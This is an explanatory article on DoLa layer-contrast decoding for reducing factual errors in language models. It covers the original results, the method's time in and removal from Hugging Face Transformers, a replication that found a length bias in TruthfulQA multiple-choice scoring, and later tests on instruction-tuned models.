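# DoLa decoding since 2023: adoption, replication and later methods

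## How DoLa works, what its authors reported, and its place in Hugging Face Transformers

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) is a method for choosing the next word when a large language model writes text. It is meant to reduce factual errors without retraining the model or giving it documents to consult. Chuang, Xie and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft proposed the method in *DoLa* (2023), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Hugging Face added DoLa to Transformers, its widely used open-source library for running language models, in 2024 and removed it in 2025. Other researchers have tested the method on newer models and proposed variants of it.

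Given the text so far, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding, the usual baseline, always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. DoLa alters the probabilities before the decoding rule picks a token.

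The alteration relies on the layered structure of the transformer, the standard design for these models. Each layer (LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, has 32) adds something to a running vector of numbers. Normally only the vector from the last layer goes to the output matrix, which produces the logits. But because the vector changes gradually, one can apply the same matrix to the vector from an earlier layer and see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This is called early exit, and researchers who use it to study a model's workings call it the logit lens.

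Chuang and colleagues examined early-exit predictions from LLaMA-7B's layers as the model answered who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. For function words such as "was", and for words copied from the question, the prediction barely changed after the middle layers, but for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" it was still changing in the last few. They then checked about 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a dataset with labelled names. On ordinary tokens, the prediction furthest from the final one came from layer 0, the word embeddings, 76% of the time. On names that figure was 36%, and more than half the time the furthest prediction came from the upper layers. They concluded that late layers may be adding factual knowledge, and that subtracting an earlier prediction from the final one would bring this knowledge out.

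### One decoding step

The vector after layer $j$ is denoted $h^{(j)}$, the output matrix is $\phi$, and the final layer, which the paper calls the mature layer, is $N$. The user chooses a set $\mathcal{J}$ of candidate layers in advance. For each new token, DoLa then proceeds as follows.

1. Apply the output matrix to the final layer and to every candidate layer, which gives one probability distribution per layer:

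$$q_j(x) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\phi(h^{(j)})\big)_x$$

2. Pick the candidate whose distribution differs most from the final one. This is the premature layer, $M$:

$$M = \arg\max_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \operatorname{JSD}(q_N \,\|\, q_j)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two distributions $P$ and $Q$ differ. It is $\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\|A) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q\|A)$, where $A$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, and $\mathrm{KL}(P\|A) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{A(x)}$.

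3. Discard every token that the final layer considers implausible. A token stays eligible only if its final-layer probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the top token's, and the authors set $\alpha$ to 0.1:

$$\mathcal{V} = \{x : q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w)\}$$

4. Score each eligible token by the log ratio of its two probabilities, and give all others minus infinity:

$$F(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

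5. Apply softmax to these scores. Exponentiating a log ratio returns the ratio, so an eligible token's new probability is its ratio divided by the sum of all eligible ratios.

The threshold and the subtraction come from contrastive decoding, an earlier method that subtracts a small, weak model's prediction from a large, strong model's. DoLa takes both predictions from a single model.

A toy example with invented numbers shows the effect. The model has to name the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, though Seattle is better known. Every token not in the table has a final-layer probability below 0.05.

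| Token | Final layer | Premature layer | Ratio | Eligible? | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | yes | 1/9 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | yes | 8/9 |
| Oslo | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 100 | no | 0 |

Greedy decoding would choose Seattle. DoLa chooses Olympia because Olympia gained probability between the two layers and Seattle did not. The row for Oslo shows why the method needs a threshold, here 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. Tiny probabilities fluctuate widely from layer to layer, and without the threshold DoLa would choose Oslo, which has the highest ratio at 100.

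The threshold also protects easy decisions. Once the final layer gives one token more than about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so DoLa keeps that token whatever its ratio. Below that level, other tokens can pass the threshold, and DoLa ranks those that pass only by how much their probability grew. A token that climbed from 0.001 to 0.06 would have a ratio of 60 and beat Olympia, whether or not it was correct. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also cannot correct misinformation that a model acquired in training.

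### The 2023 experiments

Chuang and colleagues ran their main tests on four sizes of the first LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. These are base models, trained only to predict text. The experiments did not include instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests.

The central benchmark was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person. In the open form, the model writes an answer, and two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judge whether it is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so the main figure is the share of answers that are both true and informative. In the multiple-choice form, each option's score is the probability the model gives it. MC1 is the share of questions on which the top-scoring option is right, MC2 is the share of probability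 that falls on true options, and MC3 measures how often true options rank above false ones.

FACTOR, the second factual benchmark, gives the model a long passage with four continuations, and the model must assign the true one a higher probability than the false ones. Chuang and colleagues also used two reasoning benchmarks in which the model writes out its steps: StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The table gives the scores they reported, with ordinary decoding first and DoLa second.

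| Measure | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA MC3 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 22.7 → 34.3 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
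| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |
| Milliseconds per token | 45.4 → 48.0 | 77.3 → 83.1 | 146.7 → 156.7 | 321.6 → 324.9 |

With DoLa, the share of true and informative answers rose by 12 to 17 points, and decoding was 1 to 8% slower. The 33B model's MC1 score fell, and the 7B model's GSM8K score fell slightly. The DoLa paper reports a gain of 2 to 4 points on FACTOR, but only half of the eight comparisons reach 2 points, and the smallest gain is 0.2.

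DoLa's largest gain on open-ended TruthfulQA, on the 33B model, came mostly from making the model answer more often. The model replied "I have no comment" to 8% of questions instead of 38%, which raised the share of informative answers, but the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. On the 7B model, which seldom declined to answer even without DoLa, the share of true answers rose from 30.4% to 42.1%.

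Two other methods were tested on the same open-ended questions. Contrastive decoding, with LLaMA-7B as the weak model, raised the 33B model's share of true answers to 81.5%, mainly because the model declined to comment on 63% of questions. Its combined score was 36.7, against DoLa's 49.1. Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts a model's internal activity using a classifier trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers, scored slightly higher than DoLa on the 7B model, at 43.5 against 40.8. DoLa needs such labels only to choose its candidate layers.

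That choice depended on the task. The authors divided each model's layers into two to four ranges, kept only the even-numbered layers, and used validation data to find the best range. The highest range worked best for TruthfulQA at every model size, and the lowest worked best for FACTOR and GSM8K. They suggest that short answers consist mostly of key facts, which form in the later layers, while long answers contain many tokens that require no factual knowledge.

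It is less clear how much the exact layer matters. On FACTOR, choosing layers at random did worse than ordinary decoding for the three larger models, which supports choosing them by divergence, but it did better than ordinary decoding for the 7B model. DoLa-static, a variant with one fixed layer, beat the full method on TruthfulQA for the 7B and 13B models and on most FACTOR comparisons. It usually did worse on the reasoning tasks, and on GSM8K the best fixed layer changed from one validation sample to another.

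The result hardest to reconcile with the authors' explanation is in an appendix, where contrasting the final layer with layer 0 alone still produced roughly nine-tenths of the MC2 gain at every model size (61.7 instead of 63.8 for the 7B model). Layer 0 holds only the embedding of the latest token and has processed no context, so this gain has little to do with the layer at which factual knowledge emerges.

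MC2 also depended on how the authors computed it. They found that leaving out the final softmax raised the multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA, so they left it out only for those scores. The 7B model's MC2 was 63.8 without softmax and 52.2 with it. Without softmax, an option's score is a sum of log ratios rather than the logarithm of a probability. A later replication, covered in the next section, found a fault in the multiple-choice scoring, so the open-ended results are safer to rely on here.

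DoLa had mixed results outside the LLaMA family. With MPT-7B, a base model from MosaicML, it raised the share of true and informative answers from 26.6% to 46.0% but slightly lowered the GSM8K score. GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, got worse on everything the authors tried. Its score on FACTOR news fell from 41.0 to 22.2, below the 25 expected from guessing. The authors conjecture that small models store too little knowledge for their layers to differ usefully.

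DoLa also tended to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning. To reduce this, the authors used a repetition penalty of 1.2, a standard adjustment that lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. The penalty helped DoLa on StrategyQA and GSM8K but hurt ordinary decoding, so anyone comparing the two has to choose a penalty for each.

### From research code to a library option

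At first, few people could try the method on their own models, because Chuang's *DoLa* repository supports only first-generation LLaMA and installs a patched copy of Transformers 4.28.1.

In July 2024, Hugging Face merged pull request 29619 (a proposed code change), which added DoLa to Transformers. The release notes for *transformers 4.43.0*, from the same month, list DoLa as a new decoding strategy and a significant community contribution. They credit it to the account voidism, which also hosts the original research code, so the method's first author added it to the library himself.

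In Hugging Face Transformers, a user could turn on DoLa by adding one argument, `dola_layers`, to the usual text-generation call. It accepts "low", "high" or a list of layer numbers. For models of up to 40 layers, "low" means the even-numbered layers in the bottom half and "high" means those in the top half. For deeper models, they mean the first and last 20 layers. In models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out, "low" skips layer 0, because an early exit there would more or less return the input token. The threshold stays at 0.1, with no argument to change it.

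The code prints a warning if the repetition penalty is below 1.2. It works with greedy decoding and sampling but not with beam search, which follows several candidate texts at once. It also rejects encoder-decoder models, which process the input in a separate stack, and "stateful" models, which carry a recurrent state from token to token.

The library's calculation departs from the paper's description in two places. LLaMA and similar models normalise the final layer's vector (rescale it to a standard size) before applying the output matrix. The merged code applies the output matrix to the intermediate vectors without this step, as does the version Hugging Face distributes now. DoLa in Transformers therefore compares a normalised final prediction with unnormalised earlier ones. This can weaken the method. If an early vector is short, its logits lie close together and the premature distribution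 is nearly flat. Dividing by its nearly constant probabilities then leaves the eligible tokens in the final layer's order, so DoLa picks the same token as greedy decoding.

The code also departs from the published formula in how it chooses the premature layer. It averages $\mathrm{KL}(A\|q_N)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(A\|q_j)$, where $A$ is the average distribution, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence averages $\mathrm{KL}(q_N\|A)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q_j\|A)$. The reversed form has no upper limit and gives great weight to any token that has almost no probability in one of the two layers, so it can select a different premature layer.

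The library's tests would not have revealed either point. They check that generation runs and that a few models reproduce stored sentences, such as Mistral-7B's completion of "My favourite condiment is" with a particular remark about ketchup, but they don't score factual accuracy. Hugging Face's *Generation strategies* guide demonstrates DoLa by asking a small model for the highest peak in the world, and the printed output gives Mount Everest's height as almost 9.5 kilometres, about 600 metres too high. The guide shows no ordinary output for comparison, so the example isn't evidence for or against the method. Inclusion in Transformers made DoLa easy to use and shows that the maintainers found it interesting enough to support, but it added no experimental evidence on whether DoLa makes models more factual.

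### Removal from the library

In May 2025, *Run custom generation code from the Hub* (Gante, 2025) added a mechanism that lets Transformers download a decoding method from Hugging Face's public repository site and run it with any model. This made it possible to move DoLa out of the library. The same change reorganised the manual and put DoLa under advanced methods, which "may not work correctly with all models".

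Hugging Face then copied DoLa to a community repository and deleted the built-in version. Hugging Face's *dola* file listing shows that a staff member uploaded the copy. The 2025 *transformers 4.56.0* release notes list the removal of both DoLa and contrastive search, an unrelated method for avoiding repetition.

Transformers dropped DoLa in version 4.56.0, according to the release notes. Version 4.53.0 is also cited as the cutoff, and both numbers appear in the description that Hugging Face attached to the community repository. The copied code matches DoLa as it worked in versions before 4.53.0, while the usage example requires 4.56.0 or later and includes a comment that DoLa was previously part of the library. By version 4.57.2, Hugging Face's *Generation strategies* guide no longer had a section on DoLa and pointed instead to a collection of methods that used to be built in.

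The only reason Hugging Face gave for the removal was that the code had already moved. Its July *release notes* (2025) mention a long-standing complaint that Transformers was "bloated", and it removed contrastive search at the same time, which fits a general cleanup. Nothing in the announcements suggests that the maintainers had tested DoLa and found it inadequate.

Users can still run DoLa in Transformers, but they must now name the repository `transformers-community/dola` in the generation call and set `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets Transformers run a downloaded script on their machine. A later change, *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*, required the same setting for decoding scripts already saved on the machine.

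## Replication on ten models and a fault in the original scoring

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DoLa's gains carry over to other models, as part of a study of steering methods, which change a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. The researchers ran DoLa on ten base models from seven families, with roughly 7 to 72 billion parameters. DoLa clearly helped LLaMA 7B, as it had in the 2023 experiments, but most of the other models gained little or nothing, and some got worse. The researchers also found that the original multiple-choice scoring on TruthfulQA favoured long answers, which made DoLa's gains look larger than they were.

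### The test and its results

Da Silva and colleagues used TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions and the news part of FACTOR. They left out the open-ended form of TruthfulQA because OpenAI no longer offered the GPT-3 models needed to judge the answers.

DoLa has two main settings, the candidate layers and the plausibility threshold α. For models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the team tried the lower half of the layers, the middle half, the upper half and all of them. For the larger models, they tried each quarter. They kept α at 0.1, the value in the DoLa paper, while comparing these ranges. They then used the best range to test six values of α from 0 (no threshold) to 0.9.

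The team picked the setting with the highest MC1 on TruthfulQA, or the highest accuracy on FACTOR, and reported the score from the same questions. This favours DoLa, because its score is the best of several attempts while ordinary decoding gets only one. Chuang and colleagues had been stricter, choosing the layers on one part of the data and testing on another. But the team's search wasn't exhaustive, and it would have missed any layer range that does badly at a threshold of 0.1 but well with no threshold.

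The table gives the main results as percentages, with ordinary decoding first and DoLa second. Pythia comes from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Mistral from the French company of the same name, and Qwen from Alibaba.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
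| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Converted to counts out of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, the MC1 changes show that LLaMA 7B got 50 more questions right with DoLa, Pythia 29 more and Llama 2 7B three more. The number did not change for Mistral or OLMo, and it fell by two for Llama 3 8B and by 41 for Qwen 2 72B.

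The 17-point drop in MC2 for Qwen 2 72B overstates the harm from DoLa, because the setting was chosen by its MC1 score. Another setting reached an MC2 of 60, still below the 63 of ordinary decoding.

An appendix gives baselines for three models that differ from those in the main results. For Llama 3 70B, the rounded TruthfulQA scores in the main results are the same with and without DoLa, but in the appendix ordinary decoding scores 1.5 points higher on MC1. With DoLa, Llama 2 70B loses 3 points on MC1 against the main baseline and 1 point against the appendix baseline. For Qwen 2 7B, the appendix baseline matches one of the DoLa runs to four decimal places on all three measures. This is probably a copying error, so the loss in the table above is the more reliable figure.

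Pythia's gain on TruthfulQA is hard to interpret as better factual recall. The gain came with DoLa's threshold removed, and without the threshold DoLa scored only 28% on FACTOR, where guessing would score 25%. With the threshold α set to 0.1, DoLa scored 46%, compared with 51% for ordinary decoding.

LLaMA 7B's MC1 gain also depended on removing the threshold. With the threshold at 0.1, DoLa scored 25.5, against 25.7 for ordinary decoding. A threshold makes sense when a model writes its own text, but multiple-choice options are fixed, and a single token below the threshold can rule out a whole option, even a true one. Chuang and colleagues gave such tokens a score of −1,000 instead of minus infinity, which is still a very large penalty.

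Without a threshold, the replication gave LLaMA 7B an MC1 of 31.8, an MC2 of 52.0 and an MC3 of 28.0. The DoLa paper's scores with softmax are almost identical, at 31.9, 52.2 and 28.2, even though the paper gives α as 0.1. The original multiple-choice runs may also have had no threshold.

### How the original scoring rewarded length

In a multiple-choice test, the evaluation script feeds the model each option and adds up the scores of its tokens. Normally each score is the token's log probability, so the total is the log probability of the option. For TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues instead added up DoLa's log ratios without applying softmax.

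A log probability can't be above zero, but a log ratio is positive whenever the final layer gives a token more probability than the premature layer did. If most tokens in an answer have positive scores, adding tokens usually raises the total.

The effect can be large. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Suppose the premature layer gives each of them the same probability, 1/32,000, whose natural logarithm is about −10.4. Subtracting that adds 10.4 to the ordinary log probability of every token, in true and false answers alike. An option with five more tokens than another then gains 52 more from this constant. Softmax would cancel the constant at every token.

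A toy example with invented numbers shows the reversal, using a bonus of 20 per token.

| | Short option | Long option |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 3 | 6 |
| Log probability of each token | −1 | −0.8 |
| Total | −3 | −4.8 |
| Total with 20 added per token | 57 | 115.2 |

Ordinary scoring favors short answers, since each extra token can only lower the total. Leaving out softmax gives each token a bonus, so the scoring favors long answers instead. This helps when the true answer is the longest option, and Da Silva and colleagues found several such questions in TruthfulQA.

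In their decisive check, they produced the bias without DoLa, using only the final layer's ordinary logits. They shifted the logits so that the lowest was zero, added 20 to each, and summed them over each option without softmax. They chose 20 because it gave the largest improvement. The table shows MC2 for six of the ten models, from the appendix that compares the scoring methods.

| Model | Ordinary | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Ordinary logits plus 20 |
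|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 39.6 | 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 |

For LLaMA 7B, the constant alone gives almost the same MC2 as DoLa under the original scoring. With softmax, DoLa keeps a little over half of its apparent gain. For Mistral, DoLa has no effect with softmax but seems to add almost 15 points without it. The constant raised MC2 on all ten models, but on OLMo it accounts for only a little over half of the false gain, perhaps because the real bonus varies from token to token.

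LLaMA 7B scores nearly the same on MC1 with softmax (31.8) as without it (31.6), so the fault mainly affects the size of the MC2 gain.

Length bias may also explain why contrasting with layer 0 alone kept roughly nine-tenths of the MC2 gain in the 2023 results, even though layer 0 has processed no context. Any layer that gives the answer's tokens low probabilities will add a bonus for each one.

Chuang and colleagues had disclosed the missing softmax but didn't mention length, and they gave scores with softmax only for the 7B model. The large MC2 and MC3 gains they reported for the 13B, 33B and 65B models therefore have no corrected version, and the replication didn't include those models.

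The fault doesn't undermine the FACTOR results, which used softmax according to the DoLa paper. The replication used softmax throughout and found a similar gain for LLaMA 7B. The fault also doesn't affect the original gains in true and informative open-ended answers. When a model writes text, DoLa compares candidates for one position at a time, and adding the same constant to every candidate's score doesn't change their ranking. This replication didn't test open-ended answers.

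The TruthfulQA team has also issued a new multiple-choice version to fix a separate flaw that could inflate scores. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that models performed very similarly on both versions, so that flaw is unlikely to explain DoLa's gains.

### Why the gains may not have carried over

Da Silva and colleagues blame the assumption that a model's factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. Using early exits on TruthfulQA, they tracked the probabilities of the true answer's token, the false answer's token and the top-ranked token. The probabilities of the true and false tokens both stayed low, then began to rise sharply at the same late layer.

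The previous section's toy example about the capital of Washington State shows why this matters. The final layer gave Seattle 0.50 and Olympia 0.40, but DoLa chose Olympia because the premature layer had already given Seattle a much higher probability. If the premature layer instead gives both cities 0.00005, their ratios are 10,000 and 8,000, and DoLa chooses Seattle. Subtracting the premature layer can't correct the mistake when that layer doesn't distinguish between the cities.

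The same reasoning could explain why some scores barely moved. When the premature layer's distribution is nearly flat, DoLa without a threshold gives almost the same probabilities as ordinary decoding. Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo come close to this, with all three of their TruthfulQA scores within 0.3 points of the baseline when α is 0. On FACTOR, with α at 0.1, switching between the four candidate ranges changed their accuracy by less than a point. But LLaMA 7B scored 62.5% with the lower half of the layers and only 53.7% with the upper half, worse than without DoLa.

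But this explanation doesn't show why some models improved and others didn't. The paper describes the same simultaneous rise in LLaMA 7B and Pythia, which improved on TruthfulQA, and in Llama 3 8B and Mistral, which didn't. Elsewhere, it describes LLaMA 7B as following a different pattern from OLMo and Qwen 2 72B.

The late rise could also come partly from how the authors read the layers. Their formula, like the Hugging Face code, applies the output matrix to an intermediate vector without normalising it first. If their code does the same, a short early vector would give every token a low probability, and true and false tokens would appear to rise together once the vector grew long enough. In a related test, they measured how far the running vector outweighs what each layer adds to it, taking both length and direction into account. This measure seemed to start increasing at about the layer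 where the predicted token's probability rises. A comparison with normalised early exits would help settle this, but they don't report one.

They suspected that the late rise comes from a second stage of training, which some developers now add, using higher-quality text and a much lower learning rate so that each update changes the model less. They tested this on OLMo, the only model for which they could get checkpoints, or copies saved during training. The late rise had appeared by 100 billion tokens, less than 4% of the way through the first stage, and they found no significant difference between the ends of the two stages. DoLa also did little for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, which are listed in their training details as having no second stage, and this too counts against the idea.

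Differences in architecture, such as the number of layers or the vocabulary size, showed no clear pattern. Da Silva and colleagues also speculate that the amount of training data may matter, and their list of models gives this some support. Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens and LLaMA 7B on 1 trillion, while every other model in the DoLa test with a known total trained on at least 2 trillion. But OLMo already had the late rise at 100 billion tokens, fewer than Pythia's total. Da Silva and colleagues say they lacked the resources for controlled experiments and could not confirm or rule out any of these causes.

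### Chuang's later account

Chuang returned to DoLa in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Chuang, 2026), which he submitted in December 2025, eight months after the replication first appeared. He keeps the original explanation that factual knowledge emerges at different depths from linguistic patterns, but is more explicit about what DoLa can't do. He writes that it addresses errors in recalling what a model learned in training, but is "fundamentally ill-suited" to cases where a model contradicts a document it has been given. He attributes these contradictions to attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text.

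The 2024 paper reported that the repetition penalty improved DoLa on StrategyQA, but Chuang writes in the thesis that both DoLa and ordinary decoding get worse as the penalty increases.

The thesis reprints the original results table, including the MC2 of 63.8 for LLaMA 7B. An appendix repeats the note about softmax and gives both sets of scores. Chuang doesn't reply to the replication or mention length bias in the DoLa chapter, its appendix or the thesis's conclusion. As of November 2025, the README in Chuang and colleagues' code repository had no reply either. In his conclusion, Chuang credits DoLa with a 12 to 17% improvement in factuality on TruthfulQA. The scoring fault doesn't change that figure, because it comes from the open-ended answers.

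## Controlled tests on instruction-tuned models

The replication by Da Silva and colleagues covered base models, but most people use instruction-tuned ones. In a controlled study of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DoLa produced no detectable gain on open-ended TruthfulQA. However, the DoLa part of that study was small, and older results on tuned versions of Llama 1 and 2 are mixed.

### A higher starting point

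In the 2023 experiments, LLaMA 7B with ordinary decoding gave true and informative answers to 26.9% of the open-ended questions. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) measured 61.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 76.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the newer models have fewer failures to correct. DoLa raised LLaMA 7B's score by 13.9 points, equal to about a fifth of that model's failures. The same share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's failures would be 7 to 8 points.

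The two starting scores come from different judges, so the gap between them is only approximate. Chuang and colleagues used GPT-3 models, Sun used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-235B, and *Listen to the Layers* (2026), which proposes another decoding method, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores can vary widely with the judge and its prompt. In one of Sun's comparisons, greedy decoding scored 59% with Llama-3.3-70B as judge, 70% with Qwen-235B, and 83% with Llama-3.3-70B and a different prompt.

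### Six controls and one small DoLa test

Sun, whose paper the neural-network conference ICANN accepted for 2026, compared 15 methods for making answers more truthful. The study uses six controls:

1. Train any method that needs training on data from outside TruthfulQA.
2. Use two judge models and several judging prompts.
3. Compare each method with simple changes to sampling, such as a lower temperature.
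4. Look separately at answers of similar length and at answers that aren't refusals.
5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling the results 10,000 times.
6. Repeat the evaluation with three random seeds, which moved scores by about 1.3 points.

Sun shows the effect of these controls mainly on TRACE-LD, a small trained component that adjusts a model's logits. TRACE-LD seemed to add 7.5 points when its training data overlapped with TruthfulQA. When trained on data from outside TruthfulQA, it added 1 point on 100 questions but scored 2 points below greedy decoding on all 817.

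DoLa received much less scrutiny. It needs no training, so the first control doesn't apply, and Sun reports no confidence interval, second judge's score or length-matched score for it. The table shows the main results on 100 questions, as percentages. Chuang and colleagues had also compared DoLa with two of these methods, Inference-Time Intervention and contrastive decoding. In self-critique, the model reviews its first answer and rewrites it.

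| Method | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66 | 69 | 59 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65 | 67 | 58 |
| Contrastive decoding | 93 | 61 | 57 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 68 | 65 | 56 |
| Temperature 0.3 | not given | not given | 61 |
| Self-critique | 75 | 83 | 71 |

DoLa's best setting scored one question lower than greedy decoding. The seven settings included early, middle and late ranges of candidate layers, a range with every fourth layer, and three fixed layers. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun reports scores of 58% to 60% for the seven settings and about 61% for greedy decoding, but the best DoLa score in the table is 58%. Greedy decoding scored about 61% on Sun's samples of 200 and 817 questions, so the second set of DoLa scores may come from a larger sample than the table.

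A difference of one to three points means little with samples this small. Sun calculates that the study couldn't reliably detect effects smaller than 4.8 points, but bases that limit on 817 questions in one place and 200 in another. The usual formula for this limit, applied to a single percentage near 61%, gives 4.8 points for 817 questions and almost 10 for 200, so 817 is probably right. For 100 questions it gives about 14 points, roughly the size of DoLa's original gain on LLaMA 7B, so a gain half that size could easily have gone undetected. Comparing the two methods question by question would be more sensitive, but Sun doesn't report this for DoLa and leaves DoLa out of the 817-question results. Small samples can also mislead by overstating a gain, as with self-critique, which gained 12 points on 100 questions but only 3.1 on the full set.

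Sun also had to rewrite DoLa because the original code can't run Llama 3. The paper doesn't give the new version's plausibility threshold or repetition penalty, and a poor choice of either could have hidden a gain. The results therefore suggest no detectable improvement, but they don't establish that DoLa does harm.

An earlier test on the same model gave similar results. *DeCoRe* (2024), which proposes a rival decoding method, reports scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct excluding refusals. The model gave true and informative answers 60.0% of the time with ordinary decoding, 59.7% with DoLa's "low" layers and 58.9% with its "high" layers. The paper warns against comparing these scores directly because the set of answered questions differed between methods, though refusal rates were similar, at 44% to 45%.

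### Temperature and prompting

Temperature divides the logits before softmax. A value of 0.3 makes sampling strongly favour the most probable tokens without always choosing the top one. On the full 817 questions, this setting scored 62.1%, against 61.1% for greedy decoding. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.6 to +3.5 points, which includes zero, so the apparent advantage of temperature 0.3 over DoLa on 100 questions is no more reliable than DoLa's one-point loss.

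Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before it answers, did much better, raising Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on 200 TruthfulQA questions from 61% to 73%. When Sun asked the model to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, it scored 75% with responses less than half as long as those from greedy decoding, so longer answers don't explain the improvement.

The full gain may be smaller than 12 points. Self-critique scored 73.5% in the same 200-question comparison but 64.1% on all 817 questions, and the chain-of-thought figure appears to come only from the smaller sample. The method also helped the model on two other 500-question benchmarks, adding 19.4 points on HaluEval QA, which tests for hallucination, and 5.6 on TriviaQA. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it added 29.5 and 16.0 points on those two benchmarks but lost 0.6 on TruthfulQA. Sun reports no DoLa results on HaluEval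 QA or TriviaQA.

### Subtracting layers from confident errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a form of layer contrast on errors that tuned models make with high confidence. They asked short factual questions and called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. Instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base models.

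DoLa in its original form could change few of these answers, because its plausibility threshold excludes every alternative to a token with a probability above about 91%. Longer answers are slightly more likely to be changeable. In a three-token answer, the first token's probability can be as low as 86% if the other two are certain, and another token might then pass the threshold.

Huang and colleagues used a simpler calculation. They subtracted part of an intermediate layer's logits, $z_m$, from the final layer's, $z_N$:

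$$\tilde z = z_N - \lambda z_m$$

The layer $m$ is the same for every token, whereas DoLa uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to pick a premature layer for each token. The strength $\lambda$ was 0.2 or 0.5 in the settings they report. DoLa's log ratio corresponds to a strength of 1, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. They also describe no plausibility threshold, so the subtraction can promote tokens that DoLa would exclude.

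The tests covered 24 settings on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers for each model. A setting was acceptable only if at least 97% of the correct answers stayed correct. The paper reports percentages for eight settings, which the table converts into numbers of answers. "Raw" and "normalised" are the paper's labels for two ways of scaling the subtraction.

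| Model and layer | Scaling | Strength | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 31 of 32 | raw | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Mistral, 31 of 32 | normalised | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Mistral, 30 of 32 | normalised | 0.5 | 7 | 23 | −16 |
| Mistral, 20 of 32 | normalised | 0.5 | 22 | 16 | +6 |
| Qwen3, 35 of 36 | normalised | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Qwen3, 34 of 36 | normalised | 0.5 | 8 | 89 | −81 |
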